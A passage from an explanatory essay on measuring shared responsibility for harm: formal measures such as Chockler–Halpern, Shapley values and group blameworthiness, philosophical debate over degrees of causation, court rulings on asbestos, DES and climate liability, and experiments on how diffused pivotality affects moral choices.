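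More generally, if n people contribute equally and t would have been enough, each scores 1/(n − t + 1). The denominator is the size of the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. With 100,000 contributors and a threshold of 60,000, each person scores 1/40,001. The score depends on how many contributors were surplus, not on the total. Two gunmen who each fire a fatal bullet score 1/2 each, and so would 100,000 people if 99,999 of them had been enough.

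This measure improves on asking only whether one person made a difference, because extra contributors lower everyone's score without reducing it to zero. But, like equal shares, it gives wrongdoers a reason to recruit. If three people are just enough to push the car off the quay, each scores 1. If they bring nine friends to help push, nine people would have to stand back before any one push was decisive, so each person's score falls to 1/10.

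Backups are harder to handle, because whether one halves your responsibility depends on which changes we allow when we set up the problem. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, Billy scores 0. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is decisive and she scores 1. Chockler and Halpern admit that holding this fixed may be unreasonable, since it means imagining that Billy throws perfectly and still misses. If we rule it out, we have to imagine Billy not throwing, which is one change, and Suzy scores 1/2.

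### What the person believed

All this assumes that we know what everyone did and how the outcome depended on it. People seldom know that when they act, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible beforehand. If situation s has probability p(s), and the person's responsibility in it would be r(s), then

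blame = Σ p(s) × r(s).

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A person's degree of blame still depends on whose beliefs are used, and from when. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects may have no blame given what he believed, but a great deal given what a doctor who had read the literature would have believed. Hindsight also changes the figure. Suppose that spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone is ill, the farmer has added ten percentage points of risk. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would have escaped it without the spray, so the farmer's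 degree of blame is 1/3.

Averages can also hide differences in what people knew. Suppose all ten marksmen have live bullets and know it. Nine would have to hold fire before the tenth man's shot was decisive, so each man's degree of responsibility is 1/10. Since nothing is uncertain, his degree of blame is also 1/10. A man who knows he is firing a lethal bullet then gets the same score as one who knows his rifle is probably harmless. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call responsibility.

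### Nine hundred pounds and one hundred

They also give a case in which their formula ignores a large difference between two contributors. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. Both people get the same score, although the first seems more responsible. (The paper gives the score as 1/2. By its own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either person had stayed away.)

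Their remedy is to give each act a weight and use

weight of the act / (weight of the act + weight of the other acts that would have to change).

The remedy makes no difference on this porch, because no other act would have to change and both people still score 1. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, either load would have been enough on its own, and the remedy would give scores of 900/1,000 = 0.9 and 100/1,000 = 0.1. By the same reasoning, a large polluter and a small one whose combined waste is only just enough to kill a river's fish get the same score, however we weight them.

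Another oddity is that, if the score falls as more things would have to change, someone might lower their own score by doing several harmful things instead of one. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study software agents that make a series of decisions together. They propose methods that prevent an agent from reducing its responsibility by adding to the number of its own actions that would have to change. The methods also account for how many separate causes an agent had a part in.

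### Counting sets and orders

Other measures count how often a person's act is needed across many combinations of contributors. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, start from the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was necessary for some set of actual conditions to be sufficient for the outcome. They grant that each such contribution is all or nothing, but one act may be necessary to many sufficient sets and another to only a few. They add up these contributions to get what they call a person's overall causal contribution. Their preferred measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use for voting power. Roughly, it is the number of sufficient sets to which a person's act was necessary, divided by the sum of these numbers for everyone.

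Suppose factory A pours two barrels of waste into a pond, B and C pour one each, and three barrels are enough to kill the fish. The sufficient sets are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is necessary to all three sets, B only to the first, and C only to the second. Dividing these counts of 3, 1 and 1 by their total of 5 gives A a contribution of 3/5 and B and C contributions of 1/5 each.

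The set of all three factories counts towards A's total even though it contains more waste than necessary. The standard form of the NESS test excludes such sets because it requires every member to be necessary, so the counts would be 2, 1 and 1, and A's contribution would be 1/2. Both forms of the test agree that all three factories were causes, but they give different degrees of contribution, so anyone measuring degree has to choose between them. Braham and van Hees argue for the looser form.

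The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953, is a way of dividing what a group produces. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Each gets credit for however much the total changes when they join, and the Shapley value is a person's average credit over every possible order. In the pond, the fish die when the third barrel arrives. The factories can join in six orders, and A brings the third barrel in four of them, B in one and C in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. (Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, A scores 1 and the other two score 1/2 each.)

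Now suppose that all N contributors are alike, and let v(n) be the harm that n of them do together. With nobody contributing there is no harm, so v(0) = 0. Whatever order they join in, the credits add up to the whole harm H:

[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(N) − v(N − 1)] = v(N) = H.

Each person is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so everyone has the same average credit. These N averages add up to H, so each is H/N.

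This is the share-of-the-total view again, which is surprising because the Shapley value is built entirely from the differences people make. But it averages those differences over imaginary orders of arrival, including ones in which most of the others have not arrived yet, and someone deciding what to do needs to know who is really there. In Parfit's rescue, for example, the unneeded fifth person gets credit for 20 lives, the same misleading figure that equal shares gave.

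The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility after the event. Chockler and Halpern suggest it for comparing the sole voter in a 1–0 election with one of the winner's voters in a 100–99 election. Both voters are decisive, so both score 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula, but the second may protest, "I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" If we divide each victory among the people who voted for the winner, the Shapley values are 1 and 1/100.

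### Fishermen who all expect the worst

None of these measures considers what it would have cost someone to act differently. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, adds this. Suppose that a bad outcome has probability p₁ if a person acts as they did and a lower probability p₀ if they take an alternative that costs them c more. The person's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

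(p₁ − p₀) × (M − c)/M,

where M is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger M is, the less the cost excuses. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, Bob's choice made all the difference to whether Tom died, but his blameworthiness may still be close to zero.

But p₁ − p₀ can be close to zero for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that at least ten others will, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each was right about the others, so we can't call their beliefs unreasonable, and each fisherman's blameworthiness is almost zero.

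One response is to stop people from using their beliefs about what others will do as an excuse. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) also measures responsibility by how much a choice raises the probability of an outcome, but it generally doesn't allow assumptions about how likely other people are to act in a given way. Otherwise a soldier in a firing squad could escape responsibility by pointing out that somebody else was almost certain to shoot.

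Friedenberg and Halpern instead score the group before scoring its members. They use the same kind of formula, but compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, and account for the money and effort coordinating would take. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches or lobbied for a legal limit. If no two of them speak the same language, coordinating may be almost impossible, and the group gets a low score. If a cheap system of fines would have saved the lake, the group's score is close to 1.

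They then divide the group's score among its members. The members' scores must add up to the group's score, and renaming people must not change the scores. If a person adds at least as much to every subgroup's blameworthiness in one scenario as in a second, that person's score must also be at least as high in the first. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all these conditions. So if the 100 fishermen are all alike and the group's score is 1, each gets 1/100, compared with 1/91 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. The measure keeps individual scores from being near zero, but only by returning to equal shares. Ten more fishermen would reduce everyone's score to 1/110 if the group's score stayed the same.

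When members differ, their scores do too. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, but five members vote no. One of the five thought each of the others was 60% likely to vote yes, and members could raise those chances by putting pressure on one another. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and her own is 0.073. If changing her vote had required only a quarter of the sacrifice, her score would be 0.12, while the group's would stay the same. A member who had the same beliefs but voted yes still gets 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others. Each member's score is based on her own beliefs, so the seven scores needn't add up to any one group total.

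Friedenberg and Halpern also mention an objection to dividing blame at all. In 1968, the philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. If Cooper is right, it is a mistake to require the members' scores to add up to the group's.

### A robot among pedestrians

The same problem arises in research on how robots and self-driving cars move among people. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one agent's movement reduces the choices another can make without a collision. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path leaves her fewer safe ways to move, so it is partly responsible for where she goes. But if two agents block the same moves, each scores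 0, because those moves would still be blocked if either agent were removed.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the measure to groups. If a pedestrian has n safe moves left, and would have had m if everyone in the group had stayed still, the group's score is approximately (m − n)/m. In one simulation, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian each score 0 for their effect on a second pedestrian, although together they take away two of her possible moves. Individual scores show the robot restricting only three of the seven pedestrians, while group scores show that it helps restrict all of them.

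Counting everyone in the crowd as responsible would include too many people, so the researchers look for the smallest groups that have an effect. They then rank the agents in tiers. The top tier contains agents who restrict someone on their own, and agents who do so as part of a group whose members have no effect individually. Lower tiers contain agents whose actions matter only in combination with those of agents in a higher tier. In randomised simulations with eight agents, these group effects were most common when the agents were close together and crossing aggressively.

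A ranking doesn't measure how much each agent contributed. George and colleagues suggest using the Shapley value to divide penalties among individuals, which would give half each to two agents that block exactly the same moves. They say they are measuring only causal responsibility, not intention, knowledge or wrongdoing.

### Does causation come in degrees?

In the pond, factory A's score was 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 or 1, depending on the formula. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks such disagreement is a sign that we are trying to measure something that doesn't exist. Her core argument, according to the Justice Everywhere blog post *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, is that if causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them. She concludes that the appearance of degrees is an illusion. This matters in the ethics of war, where theorists such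 as McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that civilians aren't liable to attack because they typically contribute so little to an unjust war.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, grant that people talk as if causation came in degrees, but argue that we can make sense of this talk using things that clearly do come in degrees, such as the number of barrels a factory poured. They also argue that no single quantity could do everything people want a degree of causation to do. Demirtas (2021), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends degrees of causation, pointing out how much of everyday thought relies on them. But Demirtas has also argued that moral responsibility isn't proportional to causal responsibility. If so, even a perfect measure of causation wouldn't be enough to determine how morally responsible anyone was.

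The philosopher Alex Kaiserman takes a middle position. He thinks something either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, just as a person either is or isn't an author of a book, but causes can contribute more or less, as co-authors can. In his view, how responsible someone is depends on the size of their contribution, how freely they acted and what they could have foreseen. He denies that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide like a pie, so one person's share need not shrink because someone else is also responsible.

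If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, Kaiserman thinks each is as responsible as if he had fired alone. But if it takes both bullets to kill the victim, Kaiserman thinks each assassin is only partly responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula ranks the cases the other way round, giving each assassin 1/2 when either bullet would have been enough and 1 when both were needed. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being necessary, while Kaiserman considers how close it came to being sufficient. It isn't clear which of these people ordinarily mean by "more responsible".

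Sara Bernstein is more sceptical about a similar pair of cases. She argues that the causal relations we rely on when judging responsibility are indeterminate in these cases, and that no leading theory of causation captures the morally important differences in contribution.

Michael Zimmerman, who criticised the pie picture in 1985, holds that each assassin is fully responsible even when both bullets were needed. A lone assassin's bullet also kills only under the right conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that one of the conditions is another person's shot. Kaiserman answers that when we judge responsibility, we treat the missing vest as part of the background and the other shot as a cause. That matches how people talk. But if neither assassin knew that the victim would survive a single bullet, it is hard to believe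 that either deserves less blame than an assassin who killed an ordinary man alone. Kaiserman can accept this, because he distinguishes how responsible people are for an outcome from how much blame they deserve.

### Ten contributors when six would do

Suppose ten people contribute equally to a disaster and six would have been enough. Each correctly expected the other nine to contribute, and they could all have refrained, alone or together, without losing anything.

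Suppose ten people act and any six would be enough to cause the disaster. Four others would have to hold back before any one person's act was decisive, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each person 1/(1 + 4), or 1/5. Braham and van Hees's measure counts the groups of six that include each person. There are 210 possible groups, and each person belongs to 126 of them. Everyone's counts add up to 1,260, so each person's share is 126/1,260, or 1/10. The Shapley value is also 1/10, because the disaster happens when the sixth person joins, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of being sixth if people join in random order.

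Some of the scores would change if the person were uncertain how many others would contribute. Someone who gave equal odds to five others contributing and to all nine contributing would have a degree of blame of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/5 = 0.6 and, on Halpern's definition, an individual blameworthiness of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure also accounts for costs. If coordinating would have cost the group a fifth of M, the measure would give the group 0.8 and each member 0.08.

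The last column of the table shows what happens without the four surplus people, when all six contributors are needed.

| Measure | Each person's score, ten contributors | Total of the ten scores | Each person's score, six contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/10 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Difference to whether the disaster happens | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern: responsibility | 1/5 | 2 | 1 |
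| Chockler and Halpern: blame | 1/5 | 2 | 1 |
| Halpern: individual blameworthiness | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees: causal contribution | 1/10 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value | 1/10 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern: share of group blameworthiness | 1/10 | 1 | 1/6 |

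## How courts divide harm among many contributors

Courts have to choose between such measures, because a victim who sues needs to know who will pay and how much. In civil cases, which concern compensation rather than punishment, judges have made a single contributor pay for all of the loss, part of it, or none of it. They usually start with the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The victim must prove that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful act.

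### Paying for the whole loss

When several people wrongfully cause a single injury, they are often **jointly and severally liable**, which means the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose two companies are equally to blame for a loss of $100,000. The victim can collect all of it from either company, but can't collect it twice. The company that pays can usually claim $50,000 back from the other. If the other is bankrupt, the solvent company bears the whole cost and the victim still recovers the full amount.

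The English judge Lord Devlin gave an example in which four men, acting separately, hit the same person one after another. Each man owes compensation for the wound he inflicted. But if the shock of the whole attack costs the victim a month's wages, each man owes the whole month's wages. Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords case *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) that someone who caused a harm should not pay less just because somebody else also caused it.

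Courts also have to decide what to do when only one of the wrongdoers can have caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1948, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. A bird flew up between them, and both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the lip and another in the eye. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and that pellet could have come from only one gun. Both men had the same type of gun and ammunition, so nobody could tell who had fired it.

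If the two hunters were equally likely to have fired the pellet, the probability for each was 50%. The ordinary test requires more than 50%, so Summers would have lost against both men, although one of them had certainly injured him. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that he hadn't done it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Both had been careless, and the judges thought it unfair for Summers to go without compensation because he couldn't say which of them had hit him. The hunters could divide the damages between themselves.

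One of the hunters was therefore liable for an eye that he hadn't hit. This makes the case a poor guide to overdetermination, where each person's act did contribute to the harm. But the court also quoted a rule that does cover it. If two forces are at work, one of them due to someone's carelessness, and either would have been enough to cause the harm, a jury may hold that person liable even if the other force was nobody's fault. Under this rule, as under the NESS test, someone who carelessly starts a fire that burns down a house can't escape liability by showing that lightning had started an equally big fire on the other side.

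### Paying a fraction

The rule for two hunters works badly when many companies could have caused the harm. Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies made it, all from the same formula. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer, but not until at least ten or twelve years later, when it was often impossible to find out which company had made the drug their mothers had taken. Most of the early lawsuits that reached a decision failed because the daughters couldn't identify the manufacturer.

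In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created market-share liability. It declined to apply the hunters' rule unchanged because Judith Sindell's appeal involved only five companies, and perhaps none of them had made the DES her mother took. Under the new rule, if Sindell sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the DES, each would owe the same share of her damages as its share of the market, unless it could prove that its product hadn't injured her. One company had already dropped out of the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after she was born.

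This resembles the share-of-the-total view, but the court was using market share to estimate the chance that a particular company had injured Sindell. Suppose that 1,000 women, each with a loss of $1 million, sue a company that had 20% of the market. Its pills probably injured about 200 of them, so it ought to pay about $200 million. Paying each of the 1,000 women $200,000 comes to the same amount. Each payment is wrong, because the company owes each woman either $1 million or nothing, but the total is about right.

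Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay someone it had probably never harmed. In the example, that is true of each of the 1,000 payments. The majority could reply that the errors cancel out, but they do so only because there are many victims. If DES had injured a single woman, the company would still have paid her $200,000, and no other payments would have offset the error.

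### Asbestos

English law has gone back and forth between full and partial liability for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. The more asbestos people breathe in, the greater their risk, but the disease typically takes decades to appear and nobody can tell which fibres started it. Someone who breathed asbestos dust while working for two firms therefore couldn't prove that either firm had caused the disease.

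In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception for workers with mesothelioma. They could sue any employer that had wrongfully exposed them to a significant amount of asbestos, without proving that that employer's asbestos had caused the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that this might make a firm pay for harm it hadn't caused, but thought it would be much more unjust to leave the victim with nothing. He pointed out that otherwise a firm could protect itself from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom other firms had already exposed.

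The House of Lords first decided how much each employer owed in *Barker v Corus*. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one firm, for about six months at a company later called Corus, and for some short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first firm was bankrupt, and the lower courts made Corus pay full damages, less 20% for Barker's failure to protect himself while self-employed. The House of Lords decided that Corus owed damages only in proportion to its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann argued that if employers are liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage they have done, and risks can be divided, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one.

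Dividing the loss by length of exposure could cost victims' families much of their compensation. Mr Patterson, whose case the judges heard together with Barker's, had worked for four firms that exposed him to asbestos. Two of them, which accounted for about 83% of his exposure time, were bankrupt, and so were their insurers. His family would therefore receive only about 17% of the loss.

Less than three months later, Parliament restored full liability through section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*. An employer that is liable for a victim's mesothelioma must pay for the whole loss, but may claim contributions from other wrongdoers. The UK Supreme Court considered an extreme case in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello's factory job had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 in a million, the risk from asbestos in the ordinary air, to 28.39 in a million. On those figures,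 the chance that her job caused the disease was 4.39/28.39, or about 15%. Her employer was liable for the whole loss. Lord Phillips called the law's consequences for such employers "draconian", but said that Parliament had chosen them.

Section 3 doesn't apply to lung cancer. In a 2016 case reported by the occupational health publisher At Work Partnership, the Court of Appeal extended the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer from asbestos, but held each employer liable only for its own share, so the claimant could recover only part of the loss. Hansard's *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026) records an MP asking the government to review the law so that both groups of victims get the same treatment. At present, two people who breathed the same dust in the same factories can recover very different amounts, even though their employers treated them the same way.

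### Paying nothing

Outside these exceptions, a claimant who fails the ordinary test usually gets nothing. In *Hotson*, a 1987 case that the UK Supreme Court reviewed in *Sienkiewicz*, a 13-year-old boy fell out of a tree and injured his hip. The hospital negligently missed the injury for five days, and he became permanently disabled. Doctors thought there was a 75% chance that the fall had already made this inevitable and a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented it. The trial judge found that the boy had lost a 25% chance of recovery. The House of Lords held instead that the delay had probably made no difference, so he could get no damages for the disability.

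In *Wilsher*, decided the following year, hospital staff negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby went blind. The oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the other four weren't the staff's fault. The House of Lords overturned a judgment in the child's favour because the staff's negligence was no evidence that the oxygen, rather than one of the other possible causes, had blinded the child. The later asbestos cases differed because the possible causes were all of the same kind.

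The main argument for this answer is that people shouldn't have to pay for an injury they probably didn't cause. Judges also worry about where an exception would end. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chances of survival, and the House of Lords narrowly refused to compensate him for the lost chance. Lord Hoffmann later explained that a different decision would have extended the *Fairchild* exception to all medical negligence, if not further.

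But if courts always apply the ordinary test, someone can do a great deal of harm without having to pay for it. If a hospital made the same mistake with 100 patients like the boy in *Hotson*, the delay would disable about 25 of them. The hospital would owe none of them compensation for the disability, since in every case the delay probably made no difference.

### Small shares of a changing climate

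In climate cases, there is usually little doubt that the defendant contributed, so the parties argue over whether such a small contribution counts. The Netherlands produces well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that Dutch cuts would make a negligible difference. The judges answered that each country must do its part, and that otherwise any country could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others or to its own small share. They added that no reduction is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming passes a given level.

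The remark about limited emissions concerns the effect of Dutch emissions, and the same reasoning would apply to anyone's. The worry that every country would use the same excuse is a better argument for a court than for a person deciding how to act, because a court that accepts an excuse from one country will have to accept it from others in the same position. A person who takes a flight sets no such precedent, so Glover's doubts about asking "What if everyone did that?" still apply to individual choices.

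In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE. He argued that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers above the town, filling a lake that might burst and flood his home. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, RWE had produced about 0.38% of emissions since the Industrial Revolution, so Lliuya asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000. RWE's percentage depends on which emissions the total includes. The Bundestag's *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a briefing by the German parliament's researchers, puts its share at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. The smaller share would reduce the claim to about €10,700.

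The trial court in Essen thought RWE owed nothing. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions, and that nobody could trace the harm to one emitter once all the gases had mixed. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed. It said that if Lliuya's account of the facts was right, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, even though there were other causes. The two courts may have been describing the outcome differently, since without RWE there would still have been a risk of flooding, but perhaps a slightly smaller one.

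RWE argued that its 0.38% contribution was too small to matter. The Hamm judges replied that a contribution should be compared with other contributions rather than with the total. One study ranks RWE 42nd among the world's largest emitters. The judges' comparison is a reasonable answer to RWE, but it is less helpful for small contributors, because a household's emissions are tiny compared with a power company's but normal compared with its neighbours'. The judges also said that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s and that its power station permits were no defence.

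Lliuya still lost, in May 2025. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood threatening his property within 30 years at about 1%, a risk the judges considered too small to support his claim. RWE's press release, *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025), notes that the court therefore saw no reason to investigate whether the company's emissions had caused the danger. In *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the court's remarks about liability are not binding, since the decision didn't depend on them. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have brought a similar claim in Switzerland against the cement company Holcim, over a 0.42% share of emissions.

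In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between countries, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. The court said that a country can be held responsible for its own wrongful conduct even when many others contributed to the same harm, and that an injured country doesn't have to pursue all of them. The wrong is breaching a duty, for example by failing to take proper care to limit emissions, rather than emitting greenhouse gases as such. To receive compensation, the injured country must also show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. The court thought this could be done case by case, but gave no formula for dividing a loss among several countries.

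A later German ruling was less favourable to claimants. In *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered a claim by three leaders of an environmental group that a carmaker should stop selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030 unless the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They argued that the company was using up so much of Germany's remaining carbon budget that the government would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The company had 2.88% of the world's car sales in 2019, and cars produced 7.42% of carbon dioxide emissions, so its share of emissions was about 0.2%.

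The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the claim in March 2026 on the grounds that the law sets no binding emissions budget for individual companies or consumers, and that dividing up emissions cuts is a job for legislators. The small size of the 0.2% share was not the reason. The claimants were objecting to laws they might later have to live under, not to property damage, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the Hamm court was right about claims like Lliuya's.

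### Compensation and blame

Blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total, so once one of the hunters in Summers v. Tice has paid Summers in full, the other owes him nothing but is no less to blame. Under joint and several liability, if two companies are equally responsible for the same damage, the victim can make either one pay for all of it, and the company that pays can then ask the other for half. A company can therefore be legally liable for the whole and for a fraction at once, and neither figure has to match how much it is to blame.

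Courts also often consider who can best afford the loss. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California argued that drug companies could insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers, and that liability would encourage them to make safer products. These are good reasons for making a company pay, but they don't show that it deserves more blame. Similarly, the bankruptcy of Barker's first employer affected how much Corus would have had to pay under full liability, but it didn't make Corus's conduct any worse.

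The rulings are better evidence against some of the excuses. Lord Bingham's hypothetical firm, which hires only workers whom others have already exposed to asbestos, would be just as objectionable if nobody could sue it. A moral theory that excused the firm because of what other wrongdoers had done would have the same fault as the legal rule he rejected.

However, the hunters had been careless and the employers had broken their duties to their workers, so the judges could take the wrongdoing for granted and decide only who should pay. The law firm CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the liability Lliuya claimed doesn't require fault. So none of these cases can be used to refute a contributor who denies having done anything wrong.

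## How shared contribution changes conduct and blame

Contributors who deny doing anything wrong often say that the harm would have happened without them. This argument seems to affect what people do, whether or not it is a good one. Economists have tested its effect by paying people to cause small harms, alone or alongside others. Psychologists have studied how much responsibility observers assign to members of a group, and interviewers have asked AI developers who they think is responsible for their systems.

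### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the participants, 124 chose alone, each deciding the fate of one mouse. The other 128 chose in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Any group member who chose the money got €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. Group members didn't know what the others were choosing.

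Of the people who chose alone, 46.0% took the money. Among those in groups, 58.6% did, even though a decisive choice in a group would kill eight mice instead of one. Each of the 16 groups had at least one member who took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused the money, because their own choice mattered only in that case. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to have taken the money. About half put the chance at 10% or less, but most estimates were still far too high. If 41.4% of people refuse, the chance that seven others all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 1 in 480.

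At those odds, taking the money in a group has an expected harm of 8 × 1/480, or a sixtieth of a mouse, while taking it alone kills one mouse. So the groups' behaviour may be less shocking than it seems from the number of dead mice. But people have to act on the odds they believe in. Someone who took the money believing there was a 20% chance that the others would all refuse accepted an expected harm of 1.6 mice. Anyone who put the chance above one in eight accepted more expected harm for €10 than a person who killed one mouse alone.

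Some people refused the money regardless. Among those who were certain that their choice made no difference, about 18% still turned it down, presumably because they thought killing the mice was wrong whatever the others did. (In fact, laboratories had bred all these mice for research, found them unsuitable and would normally have gassed them. The experiment therefore saved many mice, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.)

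A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People who chose alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity got €120 if everyone gave up their €10, and nothing if anyone kept it. Of the people choosing alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. All 15 groups lost their donation, and in every group at least two people had kept the money, so none of them could have saved the donation by choosing differently on their own.

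The subjects then had to choose again, which they hadn't expected. In the groups, where everyone now knew that the donation had been lost, the share keeping the money rose to about 71%. It hardly changed among people choosing alone. Chappell warns against rounding a small chance of making a difference down to zero, but these subjects had overestimated their chance, and they became more selfish as their beliefs became more accurate.

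Another 240 people chose one after another, knowing what the earlier members of their group had done. While the donation was still intact, about a third of those choosing kept the €10. Once somebody had kept it, about 95% of those who followed did the same. They are hard to blame, since the donation was already lost and giving up the money would have helped nobody. The people who went first did not have that excuse, yet 43.3% of them kept the money, about the same share as among people choosing alone. In the second round, after nearly every group had lost its donation, that share rose to 76.7%.

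### When someone else will step in

In the groups of eight, several people did harm when one would have been enough. Glover's weapons scientist instead excused his work on the grounds that someone else would do it if he didn't. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested this "replacement excuse" in a series of experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people didn't use the excuse if a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. The published version is more cautious, concluding only that the data fit the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

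Norms gave much less protection in an experiment reported in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024). Each trade in the laboratory market earned the traders money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In two versions of the market, each trader could exchange only a few units, so one person's refusal could reduce the total. In another version, any trader could serve the whole market, so a refusal just left the deal to somebody else. In the two limited markets, 16% and 32% of traders attempted trades that earned almost nothing and did a lot of harm by comparison, but in the unlimited market 83% did.

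Traders thought such trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so people were breaking a norm they still held. A market made up entirely of people with middling scruples showed the same pattern, so a few ruthless traders were not responsible for it. Ziegler and colleagues also showed some traders results from earlier sessions that led them to expect more trading by others, and those traders then traded more themselves. This is better evidence that the belief affects behaviour than the answers in the mouse experiment, where people might have given low odds to justify a choice they had already made.

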